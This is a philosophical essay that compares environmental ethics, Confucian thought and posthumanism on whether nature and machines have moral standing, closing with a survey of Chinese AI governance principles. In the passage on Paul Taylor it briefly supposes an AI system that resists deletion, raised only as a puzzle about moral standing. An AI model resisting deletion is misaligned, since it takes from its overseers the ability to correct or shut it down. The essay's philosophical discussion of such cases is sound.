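Lamb (2018) shows in *The Last Man* that if the last man acts wrongly, the old principle fails and there must be some environmental reason against what he does. The example doesn't establish what that reason is, so it doesn't prove that trees have value in themselves, though readers often take it to. The philosophers John Passmore and Thomas Hill suggested that he violates a human ideal. Others reply, as Attfield notes, that vandalism must be wrong for some reason besides being vandalism. The dispute over Wang Yangming's regret for a broken tile is much the same.

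Suppose the last man also finds a data center, still running on solar power, and smashes it. In Routley's example he destroys only living things, and Routley remarks in passing that artifacts are not alive. But Routley also held that people can have obligations concerning almost anything, including things that have no rights. Lamb quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who thought that a duty to preserve a great painting would not be a duty *to* the painting, even for the last person in the universe. Similarly, a remarkable machine could deserve protection without having moral standing.

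Donald Scherer extended the thought experiment to whole planets. Nothing lives on the planet Lifeless, while Flora has organisms that live on light, repair themselves and reproduce. According to Attfield, most people would see nothing wrong in itself with destroying Lifeless but would object to destroying Flora. A third planet might have only solar-powered machines that repair and copy themselves. Anyone who would spare Flora because of its organisms' abilities should hesitate to destroy this planet too. Someone who would spare Flora but destroy the machines without hesitation must value something else about plants.

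### Living things and the land

The American philosopher Paul Taylor thought every organism has a good of its own, whether or not it is conscious. In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Taylor (1981) builds an ethic from an attitude of respect, a set of beliefs that supports the attitude, and rules for acting on it. The key belief is that each organism is a "teleological center of life", a unified system of activities directed toward its own preservation and well-being. On this view, a drought is bad for an oak even though the oak feels nothing.

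Taylor held that all living things have the same inherent worth. He observed that humans rank mathematics above climbing trees, but only by human standards. He pictured the history of life since the first algae as a 300-foot football field on which our species occupies the last six inches. He thought the other living things would probably be better off if we disappeared.

Machines come closer to qualifying here than under Routley's example. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger before the battery dies, so some of its activity keeps it going. A follower of Taylor can answer that it does this to keep the owner's floors clean, and that a goal taken from its owner doesn't give it a good of its own. This answer would be less convincing for an AI system that resisted deletion when nobody had designed it to. But then the most troublesome machines would have the best claim to respect. The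 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem that some critics have raised about viruses. Even if HIV has a good of its own, it doesn't follow that anyone should promote it.

Aldo Leopold, an American forester, looked at the whole community instead of the single organism. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he described land as a circuit of energy. Plants take in sunlight, animals eat the plants and one another, and death and decay return most of the energy to the soil. In his "land ethic," humans belong to this community as citizens rather than conquerors. An action is right when it tends to preserve the community's integrity, stability and beauty, and wrong otherwise.

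A machine has no place in Leopold's circuit, since nothing eats it and it doesn't rot into soil. He discussed tools mainly because they let people change the land faster and more violently than evolution does, and he thought the land was more likely to adjust to gentler changes. A land ethicist would therefore judge a data center by its effects on the surrounding land, as supporters of planet-centered AI do, and give it no moral standing.

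### The wider self

Arne Naess, a Norwegian philosopher and mountaineer, contrasted two environmental movements in 1973. The "shallow" one fights pollution and resource depletion to benefit people in rich countries. His own "deep ecology" treats organisms as knots in a net of relations and rejects the picture of humans placed in an environment. It holds that all living things have value in their own right. Naess had been impressed by Sherpa guides in the Himalayas who would not set foot on mountains they held sacred.

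Naess also thought that people could identify with nature until the self extended beyond the body. His example was the Saami of northern Europe, who identify with the rivers they live by. For someone with this wider self, protecting the river is a way of looking after oneself.

The neo-Confucians had a very similar idea. According to Tang and Li, Cheng Hao wanted people to give up the small self for a "greater self" that includes all things, since nobody neglects their own limbs. Naess took inspiration from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza.

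If the self can grow to include a river, it can also grow to include a phone. Many people would miss their phone more than a river they have never seen. People identify with what they are used to, so identification can't show which things deserve care. Naess could reply that he was concerned with life, but he also spoke of rivers and mountains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for never explaining how they could have interests. Without such an explanation, he had no clear way to exclude machines.

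Andrew Brennan argues that nobody designed natural things for a purpose, which is a reason not to treat them as mere instruments. Machines, unlike natural things, are designed for a purpose. But some parents conceive a child partly so that she can donate bone marrow to a sick brother, and she is not a mere instrument, so being made for a purpose can't be enough to deprive something of moral standing.

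Freya Mathews, an Australian philosopher influenced by Daoism, is more open to including human-made things. She believes that the world as a whole has something like a mind, and she counts old suburbs and derelict factories as parts of a living cosmos that people should respect. She would rather work with what is already there than demolish it. This is a good argument for repairing old servers, but it gives them no more moral standing than the building that houses them.

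### Humans who complete the cosmos

Tu finds in Confucianism an "anthropocosmic" view, in which people are part of the cosmic order, whereas anthropocentrism cuts them off from the natural world. In this view, moral growth starts with the self and moves outward. Concern for one's family overcomes selfishness, concern for the community overcomes favoritism toward the family, and concern for all humanity overcomes nationalism. Tu thinks people who stop there are still too self-sufficient, so their concern must also extend to nature and heaven. Tucker describes similar circles of commitment, from family and school to the universe.

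Naess could accept most of this. But Tu also gives humans the task of helping heaven and earth nourish all things and so completing the triad, which deep ecology doesn't. *Confucian Depth Ecology as a Response to Climate Change* (Sellmann, 2025) quotes an even stronger claim from Xunzi, that without people of exemplary character, heaven and earth would lack any principle of order. This contrasts with Taylor's view that the living community would do well without us.

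This gives Confucians their own explanation of what the last man does wrong. He spends his last days destroying living things when he is supposed to help nourish them. This explanation improves on Hill's and Passmore's because the human ideal the last man violates is about the good of other things, so it includes a reason why the destruction matters.

Routley might still have been suspicious of this ideal. He criticized a minor Western tradition in which humans perfect nature by bringing out its potential. He said its followers mostly measured perfection by usefulness to people and would end up farming every wild place. The *Doctrine of the Mean* escapes part of this criticism because it tells people to realize the nature of things, not to make them useful. However, a Confucian who sees humans as nature's partners may find it hard to explain why humans should leave a swamp alone.

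Tu presents the Confucian view as a single vision, but Yao (2014), in *An Eco-Ethical Interpretation of Confucian Tianren Heyi*, finds two contradictory orientations in Confucian discourse, one centered on humans and the other on heaven. They roughly correspond to the two main camps of twentieth-century Western environmental philosophy. Yao thinks the heaven-centered orientation supplies a metaphysical and religious framework, which built ecological prohibitions into religion and government, while the human-centered one adds practical values and gives meaning to people's care for their environment.

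An official could defend a ban on felling trees in spring as part of heaven's order or on the grounds that the villagers will need timber later. Both reasons support the ban, but if a merchant offered the villagers enough money to live comfortably without the forest, only the appeal to heaven's order would still support it.

Yao reports that contemporary Confucians are trying to unify the two orientations. Until they succeed, his account seems closer to the texts than Tu's, because Xunzi's advice to use what heaven ordains is hard to reconcile with Zhang Zai's view of all things as companions. The two orientations also help explain how writers on AI can draw both "people first" and "humans are not supreme" from the same tradition.

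Sellmann's proposal, a Confucian "depth ecology", tends to emphasize heaven. He prefers "depth" to "deep" because he thinks "deep" can suggest an observer judging nature from outside. This is unfair to Naess, who began his 1973 article by rejecting that picture. Sellmann's more distinctive contribution is to revive an old Chinese idea that nature and human conduct resonate with each other. According to ancient ordinances, if a ruler carried out the commands meant for summer in the first month of spring, the wind and rain would come out of season and the plants would wither early. Sellmann thinks this idea anticipates the discovery that human behavior can change the climate.

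The resemblance is slight, since the ordinances blame bad weather on badly timed commands and rituals, not on burning fuel. But a modern Confucian could drop that claim and keep the advice to fit human work to the season.

Depth ecology also values the inanimate environment, which might seem to include machines. Sellmann quotes the psychologist James Gibson, who thought it a mistake to treat the natural and the artificial as two separate environments. Gibson was warning that people have altered their one world wastefully and thoughtlessly, so his remark is a better reason to ask how a data center affects its valley than to treat the computers as companions.

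### Equal or graded concern

Most of these views hold that people should care about more than human beings, but they differ on how much. Naess said that living things are equal "in principle", and explained that any realistic way of life involves some killing and exploitation. This is honest, but it gives no way to decide which killing is acceptable. In the 1980s he retreated to the claim that human and nonhuman life both have value in themselves, without saying that their value is equal.

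Gene Spitler objected to Taylor that if all living things had equal worth, killing a wildflower would be as bad as killing a human. Taylor's reply, *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983), maintains that the biocentric outlook is still reasonable. In *Inherent Worth, Respect, and Rights*, Lombardi (1983) gives up equality instead, accepting reasons for ascribing inherent worth to all living things but arguing that it comes in levels because different kinds of life have different capacities. On this view, rights can belong to humans alone.

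Confucians had graded their concern from the start. Chenyang Li applies Mencius's ranking of kin, people and things to AI. The ranking comes from a passage (7A45) that treats affection, humaneness and care as different attitudes, so caring for an ox doesn't mean treating it with humaneness. Zhu Xi explained in his commentary that "things" here means animals and plants, and that caring for them means taking them in season and using them sparingly. Someone could therefore care for a forest in this sense and still cut some of it down.

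In *Instructions for Practical Living*, a record of Wang Yangming's teaching, a student asks him how this ranking fits with forming one body with all things. Wang replies that we love both plants and animals, yet can bear to feed plants to animals, and that we love both animals and people, yet can bear to slaughter animals to feed our parents, make sacrifices and entertain guests. He adds that if one basket of rice and one bowl of soup can keep only one person alive, we save a parent over a stranger, though we love both. Wang thought this order was part of the pattern of things, not a mere preference.

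A modern version of Wang's bowl of soup might be a small generator during a long blackout. A woman can use it to power only one of four things: her father's oxygen machine, a stranger's oxygen machine, the heater in her tropical fish tank, or a companion robot that will lose its memory if its battery dies. Wang would tell her to choose her father, then the stranger if her father were safe, and then presumably the fish. The robot would come last, if it counted at all. Taylor's equality gives her no reason to put either man before the fish, so he would need further principles to justify the choice almost everyone would accept. Leopold's ethic hardly applies, because her choice will make little difference to the land.

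Wang ranks people before fish because of the kind of beings they are, and her father before the stranger because of his relationship to her. Lombardi uses only the first kind of ranking. If worth depends on capacities, an AI system that surpassed humans in all the relevant ones might deserve to come before us. Ranking by closeness might instead lead a lonely man to put his chatbot before a neighbor he has never met.

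A Confucian has a fairly good answer to the lonely man, because kinship involves more than feeling close. The woman's father fed her when she was helpless, so she owes him something whether or not she enjoys his company. The lonely man has no such history with his chatbot. But this answer would be weaker if robots raised children, a possibility neither Mencius nor Wang had any reason to consider.

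### May the whole sacrifice its parts?

The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott once defended a strict form of the land ethic, in which only the biotic community has value in itself and its members matter for what they contribute to it. He accepted that people should cull white-tailed deer if the community needs it. The same reasoning seems to apply to humans, who are also members and far more destructive than deer. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, condemned this disregard for individuals as "environmental fascism". Naess also distanced himself from the land ethic because he feared its totalitarian implications. The danger is not purely theoretical, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions terrorists who claimed ecological motives.

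Callicott responded by giving value to individuals as well and arranging duties in layers. Duties to older and closer communities, such as the family, come before duties to newer and more impersonal ones, and duties based on stronger interests come before those based on weaker ones. These two principles conflict if a father can either buy his daughter a new phone or pay for medicine that a stranger's child needs to survive, because the first favors the phone and the second favors the medicine. Y. S. Lo pointed out that Callicott needed another principle to settle such conflicts, and that he had been assuming the stronger interest usually wins. Callicott later adopted the suggestion but warned against expecting too much precision.

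The layers look very Confucian. In Wang's example of the soup, both lives are at stake, so the soup goes to the closer person. Mencius also recognized that some interests are stronger than others. When a king kept fat horses while his people starved, Mencius told him that he was leading animals to devour people (1A4). So Confucians can answer Regan's charge much as Callicott does. Humaneness toward people comes before care for things, so protecting a forest can never require sacrificing a person.

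This protection comes from the grading, not from the unity. On its own, the image of one body is rather dangerous, because it could justify sacrificing a part for the whole, as surgeons cut off a limb to save a patient. The grading also protects those at the bottom less. Regan held that animals with beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of the future have a right to respectful treatment, whereas Wang allows people to slaughter them just to entertain guests. Callicott's second principle would count against that too, since the animal's interest in living is surely stronger than the guests' interest in the meal.

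Val Plumwood, an Australian feminist philosopher, raised a different objection to the wider self. People usually feel freer to do as they like with themselves than with somebody else. If the river is part of me, I may feel entitled to dam it, just as I feel entitled to cut my own hair. Plumwood thought deep ecologists failed to respect nature as something independent, with purposes other than ours.

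Her objection is serious for Cheng Hao, who rejected even the word "joining". It is less serious for Tu, who reads Wang's one body as a "highly differentiated" kind of connection, and for Zhang Dainian, whom Tang and Li quote as saying that unity does not deny distinction. Both can say that a good person feels the river's loss without believing that she is the river.

Plumwood's warning is also useful to people who think of an AI assistant as an extension of their own minds. They may forget that a company owns it and can change what it recommends. They would be safer if they thought of it as capable but separate from them, and run on the company's behalf.

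### Who speaks for heaven?

Even when duties are well ordered, someone has to decide what the whole requires. In ancient China, the Zhou kings claimed to know, and said that heaven had chosen them because it was just. But Sellmann points out that the *Book of Poetry* also contains complaints that heaven is unjust and unkind. He suggests that such passages may have inspired Mencius to treat rebellion as one of the ways heaven replaces a bad ruler. On that view, the people's suffering was evidence that the king was bad rather than that heaven was unjust.

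The same doctrine could therefore justify a ruler or his overthrow. This made it less one-sided than Regan might have feared, but also nearly impossible to test, because a rebel's success was taken as proof that he had heaven's mandate. Tu admits that modernizers have misused Confucianism to justify authoritarian government. He hopes that a fuller religious and ecological Confucianism would prevent this. It might, but if nature is sacred, a ruler can also claim authority by speaking for nature.

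Western environmentalists have faced a similar problem. The Indian historian Ramachandra Guha accused conservation groups from rich countries of acting as "green missionaries" whose campaigns for wilderness further dispossess poor and indigenous people. These groups spoke for the forest while the people who lived in it had little say.

A government today could feed satellite images and river data into an AI system and announce what the planet needs. This would sound more scientific than a court astrologer's announcement, but officials would still have chosen the data and decided how much a marsh is worth compared with a village. Mencius quoted an old saying that heaven sees as the people see and hears as the people hear (5A5). By that standard, the villagers should be able to inspect the system's assumptions, dispute its conclusions and vote out the officials who relied on it.

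## How does it compare with posthumanism?

Posthumanists include machines from the beginning, while philosophers who start from forests and animals have trouble deciding where machines fit. They deny that a sharp line separates humans from animals, things or machines, so they come closer than most Western thinkers to the claim that humans, nature and machines belong to one order. Some of their vocabulary, such as "entanglement" and "becoming-with", would fit easily into an essay on gongsheng.

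Posthumanism is easy to confuse with transhumanism, which aims to enhance humans. Suppose a woman gets a brain implant that helps her remember names. A transhumanist would want to know how much her memory has improved and whether the next implant could improve it further. A posthumanist would be more likely to ask who owns the data, and whether her memory was ever hers alone, since she already relied on her phone, her diary and her husband. Transhumanists generally admire the independent, self-directing individual and want to give that individual more power, while posthumanists think no such individual ever existed. The symbiosis principles of Zeng, Lu and Sun are transhumanist in requiring advanced AI to help people who ask to upload their minds, though they also call for concern for plants and animals.

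### Four accounts

Donna Haraway, an American historian of science, published *A Cyborg Manifesto* in 1985. A cyborg is a hybrid of machine and organism. Haraway argued that people had already become cyborgs, because science had worn away the boundaries between humans and animals and between organisms and machines. She found machines "disturbingly lively" and people "frighteningly inert". She saw the cyborg as a product of militarism and capitalism, but hoped that it might not remain loyal to them. She wanted people to enjoy the confusion of boundaries and to take responsibility for the ones they draw.

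Haraway later wrote more about "companion species", such as dogs and people, which have shaped each other over thousands of years. In *Sympoiesis* ("making-with"), a chapter of a 2016 book, she argues that nothing makes itself. One of her examples is a small Hawaiian squid that hides from its prey with the help of bacteria that glow like the night sky. Unless the right bacteria infect the young squid in the right place at the right time, it never develops the pouch that houses them.

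Haraway dislikes the label "posthumanist". Goodeve (2017) quotes her as calling herself "a compostist", because living things break down and become part of one another, as in a compost heap. A review, *Telling Tales in Troubled Times*, objects that she conflates two different ideas, "the Posthuman" and "posthumanism". Her claims still fit posthumanism well enough.

For the French sociologist Bruno Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens, such as a speed bump. A driver slows down to protect the car's suspension, perhaps without thinking of the children nearby, so the town has used concrete to do part of a police officer's job. Latour wanted sociologists to trace the whole network of drivers, laws, concrete and children without deciding in advance that only the people in it act. This is a rule for describing events, and it doesn't imply that the concrete matters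 morally in the way the children do.

Karen Barad, who trained as a physicist, makes a more radical claim. The 2003 essay *Posthumanist Performativity* starts from an experiment in which light passes through two slits and forms a pattern typical of waves. If physicists change the apparatus to detect which slit each particle of light goes through, the pattern disappears. Niels Bohr concluded that "wave" and "particle" describe the light together with the apparatus, not the light alone. Barad extends this to everything, arguing that things get their boundaries and properties through their relations, which Barad calls "intra-action", rather than having them beforehand. In the interview *Intra-actions*, Barad adds that individuals do exist, but only within such relations.

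Speed and Disley have applied these ideas to data-driven systems. A bank's scoring program, for instance, helps create the category of "risky borrowers", and people placed in it pay higher interest and become more likely to default. But the applicant had a name, a job and some debts before the bank scored her. Though Barad denies that extending the experiment with light to people is only an analogy, the experiment doesn't show that people depend on their relations as completely as Barad believes.

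The philosopher Rosi Braidotti thinks European humanists modeled "Man" on a healthy white European male and so left out most humans as well as all animals. She replaces Man with *zoe*, Greek for "life", a force that runs through people, animals and the earth and is now bound up with technology. Like the deep ecologist Naess, she draws on Spinoza. The essay *There Are No Extinctions in Relations without Bodies* objects that her idea of a single life force leaves out particular bodies and what affects them. This is a serious gap in an ecological theory, because life in general continues even when a species goes extinct.

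### Real likenesses and shared words

The table compares these views with a common neo-Confucian reading of the unity of heaven and humanity. Neither side is uniform.

| | The unity of heaven and humanity | Posthumanism |
|---|---|---|
| What is a self? | A person who can grow until they form one body with all things | A knot of relations with no fixed core |
| Is the order given or made? | Given, along with how things should go | Made and remade, though not at will |
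| Are relations ranked? | Yes: parents before strangers, people before animals | Often not |
| What must a person do? | Cultivate virtue | Ask who draws the boundaries and who gains from them |
| Where do machines stand? | Among the ten thousand things, as vessels | Already inside human life and action |

Both traditions reject the self-contained individual. Haraway and the Chinese advocates of gongsheng both draw on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that complex cells arose when simpler microbes merged. Haraway also warns, much as Song does, that a symbiosis needn't benefit everyone in it.

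But the Confucian self has a direction in which to grow. Mencius thought people are born with the beginnings of goodness and can develop them, whereas Haraway's cyborg has no original nature or lost unity to recover. She describes cyborgs as "wary of holism", while Cheng Hao's view is holistic.

Both sides talk about connection but mean different things by it. Huayan Buddhists taught that each thing contains all the others. Haraway (2016) writes in *Tentacular Thinking*: "Nothing is connected to everything; everything is connected to something." Her version is more useful to anyone who wants to change how people build AI, because an inspector can trace a particular chip to a particular mine but can't inspect the connection of everything with everything.

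The two also differ over harmony. In a passage quoted in Libarynth's *Reading notes*, Haraway rejects reconciliation and restoration as goals and hopes instead for "partial recuperation", with people and other creatures getting on together as best they can. In *Tentacular Thinking* she describes Gaia, the earth's system of living and physical processes, as unable to care what humans or other creatures want. A Confucian who hopes to help heaven and earth nourish all things would find this bleak, though Xunzi might have agreed, since he thought heaven follows constant laws no matter who rules.

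Whether the order is given or made has consequences for AI. Song can appeal to natural ways of life when she argues that people should sometimes suppress AI. Posthumanists who think people draw and redraw the line between nature and culture can't use this argument. If they want to ban a machine, they have to point to someone or something it harms, which is a stricter test.

A few Chinese thinkers are close to the posthumanists here. Wang Fuzhi held that there was no dao of archery before people had bows, so for him at least part of the order came into being along with things like bows. Barad, for their part, thinks the material world limits how people can redraw boundaries.

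The two traditions differ most over ranking. Suppose bird flu reaches a farm, and a vet has enough protective equipment for either the farmer's family or the hired workers, and no way to save the hens. Mencius and Wang Yangming would tell her to put people before hens, though they would also have the farmer favor his own family. Latour would help her trace how the virus moved through the ventilation, the feed trucks and the workers' boots, but she couldn't decide whom to protect from a list of actors. *There Are No Extinctions in Relations without Bodies* calls Haraway's view of the world both flat and not flat, and Haraway does seem to hold both positions. To guide the vet, posthumanists need some ranking, which they can't derive from the claim that everything acts.

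Posthumanists deal with politics better. Haraway said in the interview *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006) that her manifesto came out of position papers for American socialist feminists in the years after Ronald Reagan's election. In *Tentacular Thinking* she objects to blaming humanity for the state of the planet. She would rather name the present age after capitalism, and traces the damage to plantations, mines, slavery and the trade in sugar and metals, long before the steam engine. Song and Tang Shiqi, by contrast, begin with individuals who must become better people.

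If a data center empties a village's wells, a Confucian manager should examine his conscience, while a posthumanist would want to read the contract and find out who missed the public hearing because it was held on a working day. The posthumanist approach would help the village more, unless the manager is very conscientious. But it depends on someone caring enough to read the contract, and Confucians have thought harder about how people come to care.

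Machines are firmly established in posthumanism as actors, but not always as companions. Even Haraway is now less known for her work on them. *Donna Haraway* (2025), the Praemium Erasmianum Foundation's announcement of a Dutch prize, credits her with extending her thinking to "all living beings", which would exclude the machine part of the cyborg.

### Moral standing from relationships

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel approach the moral standing of robots from the idea that relations come first. Most philosophers would first decide which inner property gives a being moral standing, such as the ability to feel pain, then find out whether a robot has it, and then work out how to treat the robot. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think this method gets stuck in the first two steps, because people disagree about which property matters and nobody can look inside another being to check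 for feelings.

Relational theorists argue that in practice people respond first and give reasons later. A family that names a piglet and feeds it from a bottle will probably refuse to eat it, though its nervous system is just like that of the pig whose meat is in their freezer. On the relational theory, moral standing arises in such relationships, and a robot could acquire it in the same way, regardless of what goes on inside it.

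This theory is appealing for someone who wants to include machines in one order, because it doesn't need the strong metaphysical unity on which Wang Yangming's regret for broken tiles seems to rest. It also avoids the problem that belonging to the cosmos is too easy a test, since people have relationships with only some machines. But it is in one sense rather human-centered, because it makes standing depend on human responses.

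### Rites instead of rights

Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, who work on business ethics, also start from relationships, but they use Confucian sources and reach a different conclusion. Gunkel asks whether robots can and should have rights. Kim and Strudler think rights turn people and robots into opponents and would give robots roles and obligations instead.

Their central idea is the rite (*li*, 禮, a different word from the *li* that means pattern). A rite is a series of acts, usually by more than one party, through which the parties recognize the value of what they are doing together and take a stance toward each other. A handshake is a rite because neither person forces the other's arm up and down, and each shows respect by playing a part.

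Kim and Strudler use an example from basketball. If the point guard fails to pass to a teammate standing open under the basket, the teammate doesn't say the guard violated her right to the ball. Anyone on the team can complain, because the guard let the team down. Kim and Strudler apply this to Atlas, a humanoid robot that engineers kicked and pushed to test its balance. An engineer who recklessly endangered Atlas would fail in his role on the project, but he wouldn't violate the robot's rights. Kicking it as a test may be fine, but kicking it for fun would damage his character.

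Kim and Strudler also quote an exchange in the *Analects* (5.4) in which Confucius tells Zigong, the disciple who later appears in the story of the well-sweep, that he is a vessel. When Zigong asks what kind, Confucius answers that he is a jade vessel for sacrifices. Kim and Strudler take the vessel to be sacred because of its part in the rite rather than its usefulness. This is an ingenious way to find honor for a made thing in a Confucian classic. However, Confucius also said that a person of real virtue is not a vessel (2.12), so his answer may have been a polite way of telling Zigong that he still fell short of real virtue.

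Kim and Strudler concede that today's robots lack the mental and emotional capacities to take part in Confucian rites. They expect later robots to come close enough to do so, at least if a mind is defined by what it does. In case consciousness is also necessary, they compare robots to Japan's sacred mountains, which people respect without thinking them conscious, and argue that we degrade ourselves when we mistreat something made in our image. They also accept that the model suits families and teams better than strangers, who still need individual rights.

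The basketball example works because a missed pass is a loss to the whole team. If the guard punched her teammate, the teammate would have a complaint that nobody else on the team shared. This difference doesn't matter for a robot that can't suffer, and rites without rights may be enough. But if robots could ever suffer, Kim and Strudler's proposal would give them duties but no protection.

### Can a company design a relationship?

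If relationships create moral standing, a manufacturer can create it on purpose. Two robots might run the same software, but one is a gray box, while the other has large eyes and a soft voice and tells its owner every evening that it missed her. She will probably come to love the second, and the relational theory seems to imply that it deserves more than the box does. A hen in a shed with 20,000 others can certainly suffer, though it has no relationship with anybody. The relationships between slaveholders and the people they enslaved were themselves wrong.

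Defenders of the relational theory can reply that designers can also fake inner properties. A company could program a robot to scream when dropped, so looking for signs of pain is no safer. They can add that people can criticize relationships and have often changed how they relate to others, including animals. Both replies have some force. But criticizing a relationship requires a standard from outside it, and the obvious one is whether the relationship hurts anyone, which is the kind of inner property the theory was supposed to do without.

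A combined view seems more reasonable. The ability to suffer would be enough for moral standing, so a hen would have it even if nobody had ever met her. Relationships could then create further duties, such as a family's special duties to its own dog.

Kim and Strudler could give a different reply, based on sincerity. Confucius called the "village goody man", who appears virtuous to everyone but isn't, a thief of virtue. Kim and Strudler locate the fault in the pretense, and say that robots needn't pretend to have inner feelings. This suggests a rule for designers. A robot may wish its owner good evening as a matter of manners, but it shouldn't say that it missed her unless it can miss people. The rule would remove much of the manufactured affection, but it would still allow physical features such as large eyes.

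Researchers at MIRRORLab, a robotics group at the Colorado School of Mines, propose another Confucian test of a good relationship. They think a robot should care about its human teammates' moral growth, and that a good friend objects when a friend does wrong. A product will rarely object if its maker depends on keeping customers happy.

### A robot named Fir

Xu and Ge (2024), in *AI as a Child of Mother Earth*, try to turn ideas like these into design. They draw on posthumanism, deep ecology, feminist environmental thought and Indigenous practices. Their main hypothesis is that how people treat AI and how they treat nature reinforce each other, a link they call "cultural symbiosis". If a woman gets used to a home AI that obeys her every command, they think, she will come to expect the same of a forest. Redesigning the AI might therefore improve her relationship with the forest.

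They illustrate it with a story set in the future. The narrator studies forest fires and lives with a robot named Fir, which looks like a fir tree, runs on sunlight and introduces itself as a child of Mother Earth from the Pacific island of Viti Levu. In the mornings, the two pour a little tea onto the garden soil to honor the earth. Fir guesses the narrator's mood and admits that its accuracy is 60.58 percent. Later the narrator plans to prevent fires by reducing the number and variety of fire-adapted plants, and Fir asks how that would affect the forest in the long term. The two revise the plan over more tea.

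Xu and Ge derive four proposals from the story:

- Devices should reveal their origins, including the materials, energy and labor that went into them.
- They should connect people with the wider living world.
- They should engage the whole body, for example through touch and movement, and not only words.
- They should sometimes slow people down and raise awkward questions, especially about beings that aren't present.

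The first proposal is the most original, but it could lead to either honesty or advertising. A vacuum cleaner that told its owner which mine its cobalt came from and what the miners earned would give the owner an honest relationship with it, while one that merely called itself a child of the earth would be advertising. Fir is uncomfortably close to advertising. The narrator learns from the product manual that designers made Fir to commemorate an extinct tree, so the manufacturer chose her affinity with plants as deliberately as the other company chose the large eyes.

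The fourth proposal addresses the worry about flattery, because Fir objects where an agreeable assistant would go along. It also resembles MIRRORLab's idea of the friend who speaks up. Xu and Ge admit that their story is more harmonious than real interdependence would be, and that the home in it is orderly and privileged.

Xu and Ge offer a story and a set of principles, but no trial with users. A 2026 experiment with AI travel agents has since indirectly tested part of their fourth proposal, showing that instructions can get an AI system to take absent creatures into account. But the experiment measured how the models behaved, while Xu and Ge's hypothesis is about people. To test it, researchers could give some households an assistant like Fir and others an ordinary one for a year, and compare how much water they use, what they buy and whether they support protecting a local wood. The households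 with Fir might become more caring, or they might feel that they had already done enough for the earth through the morning tea.

### If everything acts, who answers for harm?

Suppose an AI system opens the gates of a dam at night, and the water drowns two campers downstream. Heavy rain had filled the reservoir, and algae had blocked a sensor that the software relied on. The engineer on duty had fallen asleep, and the company had cut the cleaning budget. Latour would count all of these as actors, and an investigator who followed his method would learn more than one who looked only for a guilty person. She might recommend a second sensor, which would save more lives than firing the engineer.

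But the algae can't explain themselves, compensate the families or promise to do better, and neither can the software, in any sense that would satisfy the families. Many things can contribute to a disaster without being answerable for it. A company that said the whole network had caused the flood would be right, but it would be avoiding the question of who should answer for it.

Posthumanists don't generally want to excuse anyone. Barad denies that agency is something a person or thing possesses, but holds that every possibility of acting brings a responsibility to contest what gets left out. On this view, the investigators must also justify where they stop. If their report ends with the sleeping engineer, it leaves out the managers who cut the budget. In Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind*, Haraway said that being a self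 involves growing more accountable for how one is embedded and acts in the world.

These ideals are demanding, but a court also has to decide who is liable for harm. Vega (2026), in *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse*, notes that posthumanists invite us to see AI as a new agent in ecological systems, and that the law hasn't settled whether developers, operators or public authorities should answer for environmental harm that algorithms cause. Governments could settle much of this in advance. For example, before a company connected an AI system to a dam, its license could name the party that must pay for any damage, whoever or whatever caused it, which would give the company a good reason to keep the system's sensors clean.

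Kim and Strudler's proposal needs a similar rule. They think a robot can have legitimate authority over people if it is competent and committed to the good of everyone involved, and they give the example of a warehouse robot that directs workers moving packages. If it sets a pace that injures a packer, they want her to feel free to object. She can tell the robot that it has failed in its role, but she will need the company to pay her hospital bill.

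## Does the ideal shape AI policy and attitudes in China?

People often contrast a holistic China with a human-centered West. This contrast is easier to test in China today than in old books, which disagree with one another. Chinese institutions have published what they want from AI, and psychologists have asked ordinary people what they want from it. A policy gives nature moral standing if it treats the loss of a marsh as a harm even when no person is worse off. It gives machines moral standing if it protects them for their own sake. A government could do both, either or neither, regardless of how often it quotes the classics.

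### What the documents protect

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* in May 2019, with Yi Zeng as lead drafter. In June, a national expert committee issued its own eight principles, which appear in English in DigiChina's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2021, a national committee published more detailed norms, and CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates their general provisions.

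In July 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, a list of thirteen points addressed to all countries. In September, the standards committee TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyze in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. In a statement on the framework, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator said it hoped all of humanity would benefit from AI.

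| Document | Who should benefit | Nature and resources | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Principles (2019) | "mankind and nature" | Sustainable development of nature and society | AI should be controllable and "serve humanity" |
| Governance Principles (2019) | "the common well-being of humanity" | Green development, saving resources | AI should be safe and controllable |
| Ethical Norms (2021) | People, whose welfare comes first on the list | Ecologically sustainable development | AI "always under human control" |
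| Action Plan (2025) | AI "in service of humanity" | Standards for energy and water efficiency | AI should be safe and controllable |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | All of humanity | Pressure on resources and energy, as a risk | Humans keep "the final decision-making authority" |

None of the five is a law, and CSET notes that the 2021 norms mention no punishments.

The Beijing Principles come closest to giving nature moral standing. They call for AI to benefit the environment as well as people, and they refer to the well-being of "society and ecology". If an ecology has well-being, it can presumably be harmed even when no person minds. The Asilomar principles, which American and European researchers had agreed on two years earlier, don't mention the environment, so comparing only these two lists gives some support for the contrast. But the Beijing Principles also call for research to serve humanity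 and conform to its overall interests, and they give no guidance for cases where protecting a marsh conflicts with the needs of a town.

The 2019 text also mentions a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". The phrase appears in a principle that calls for cooperation among regions and disciplines to avoid a malicious AI race, so the partners in this symbiosis are mostly institutions. Zeng (2020), the lead drafter, used the same phrase in slides for a talk to describe a society of humans and AI. The slides list tools, partners, and competitors or enemies as ways of seeing AI, and associate the last view with most Western countries. Zeng therefore did think in terms of a cultural contrast. His later symbiosis principles gave advanced AI protections of its own, which the 2019 text does not.

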